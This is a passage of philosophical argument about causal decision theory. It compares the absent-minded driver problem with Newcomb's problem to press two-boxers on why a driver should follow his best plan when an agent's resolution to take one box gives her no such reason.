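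A two-boxer has more to explain if he thinks that a driver without a coin should also keep to his best plan, which is to continue. CDT tells this driver to exit if he expects to continue at the other intersection. One could argue that he should continue anyway, because a driver who exits here would exit at any intersection, and so would end up in the disastrous area. This argument treats his choice at the other intersection as varying with his present choice, even though his present choice doesn't cause it. One-boxers reason in the same way about the predictor's forecast.

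The two-boxer might reply that both of the driver's choices belong to one person, but the advice seems just as good for two employees with the same rulebook, one at each intersection. The two-boxer might instead say that the driver's choices are certain to match, while a category predictor is often wrong. That difference would justify taking both boxes from a category predictor, but not from a perfect model that has no experiences.

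The two-boxer could also say that the driver should continue because he planned to. But an agent might resolve to take one box before a predictor builds an accurate model of her, and CDT tells her to break that resolution once the predictor has filled the box. If planning to continue gives the driver a reason to do so, the two-boxer has to explain why her resolution gives her no reason to take one box. The alternative is to accept that, under CDT, a driver without a coin has no stable choice on the road and no reason there to follow his best plan.
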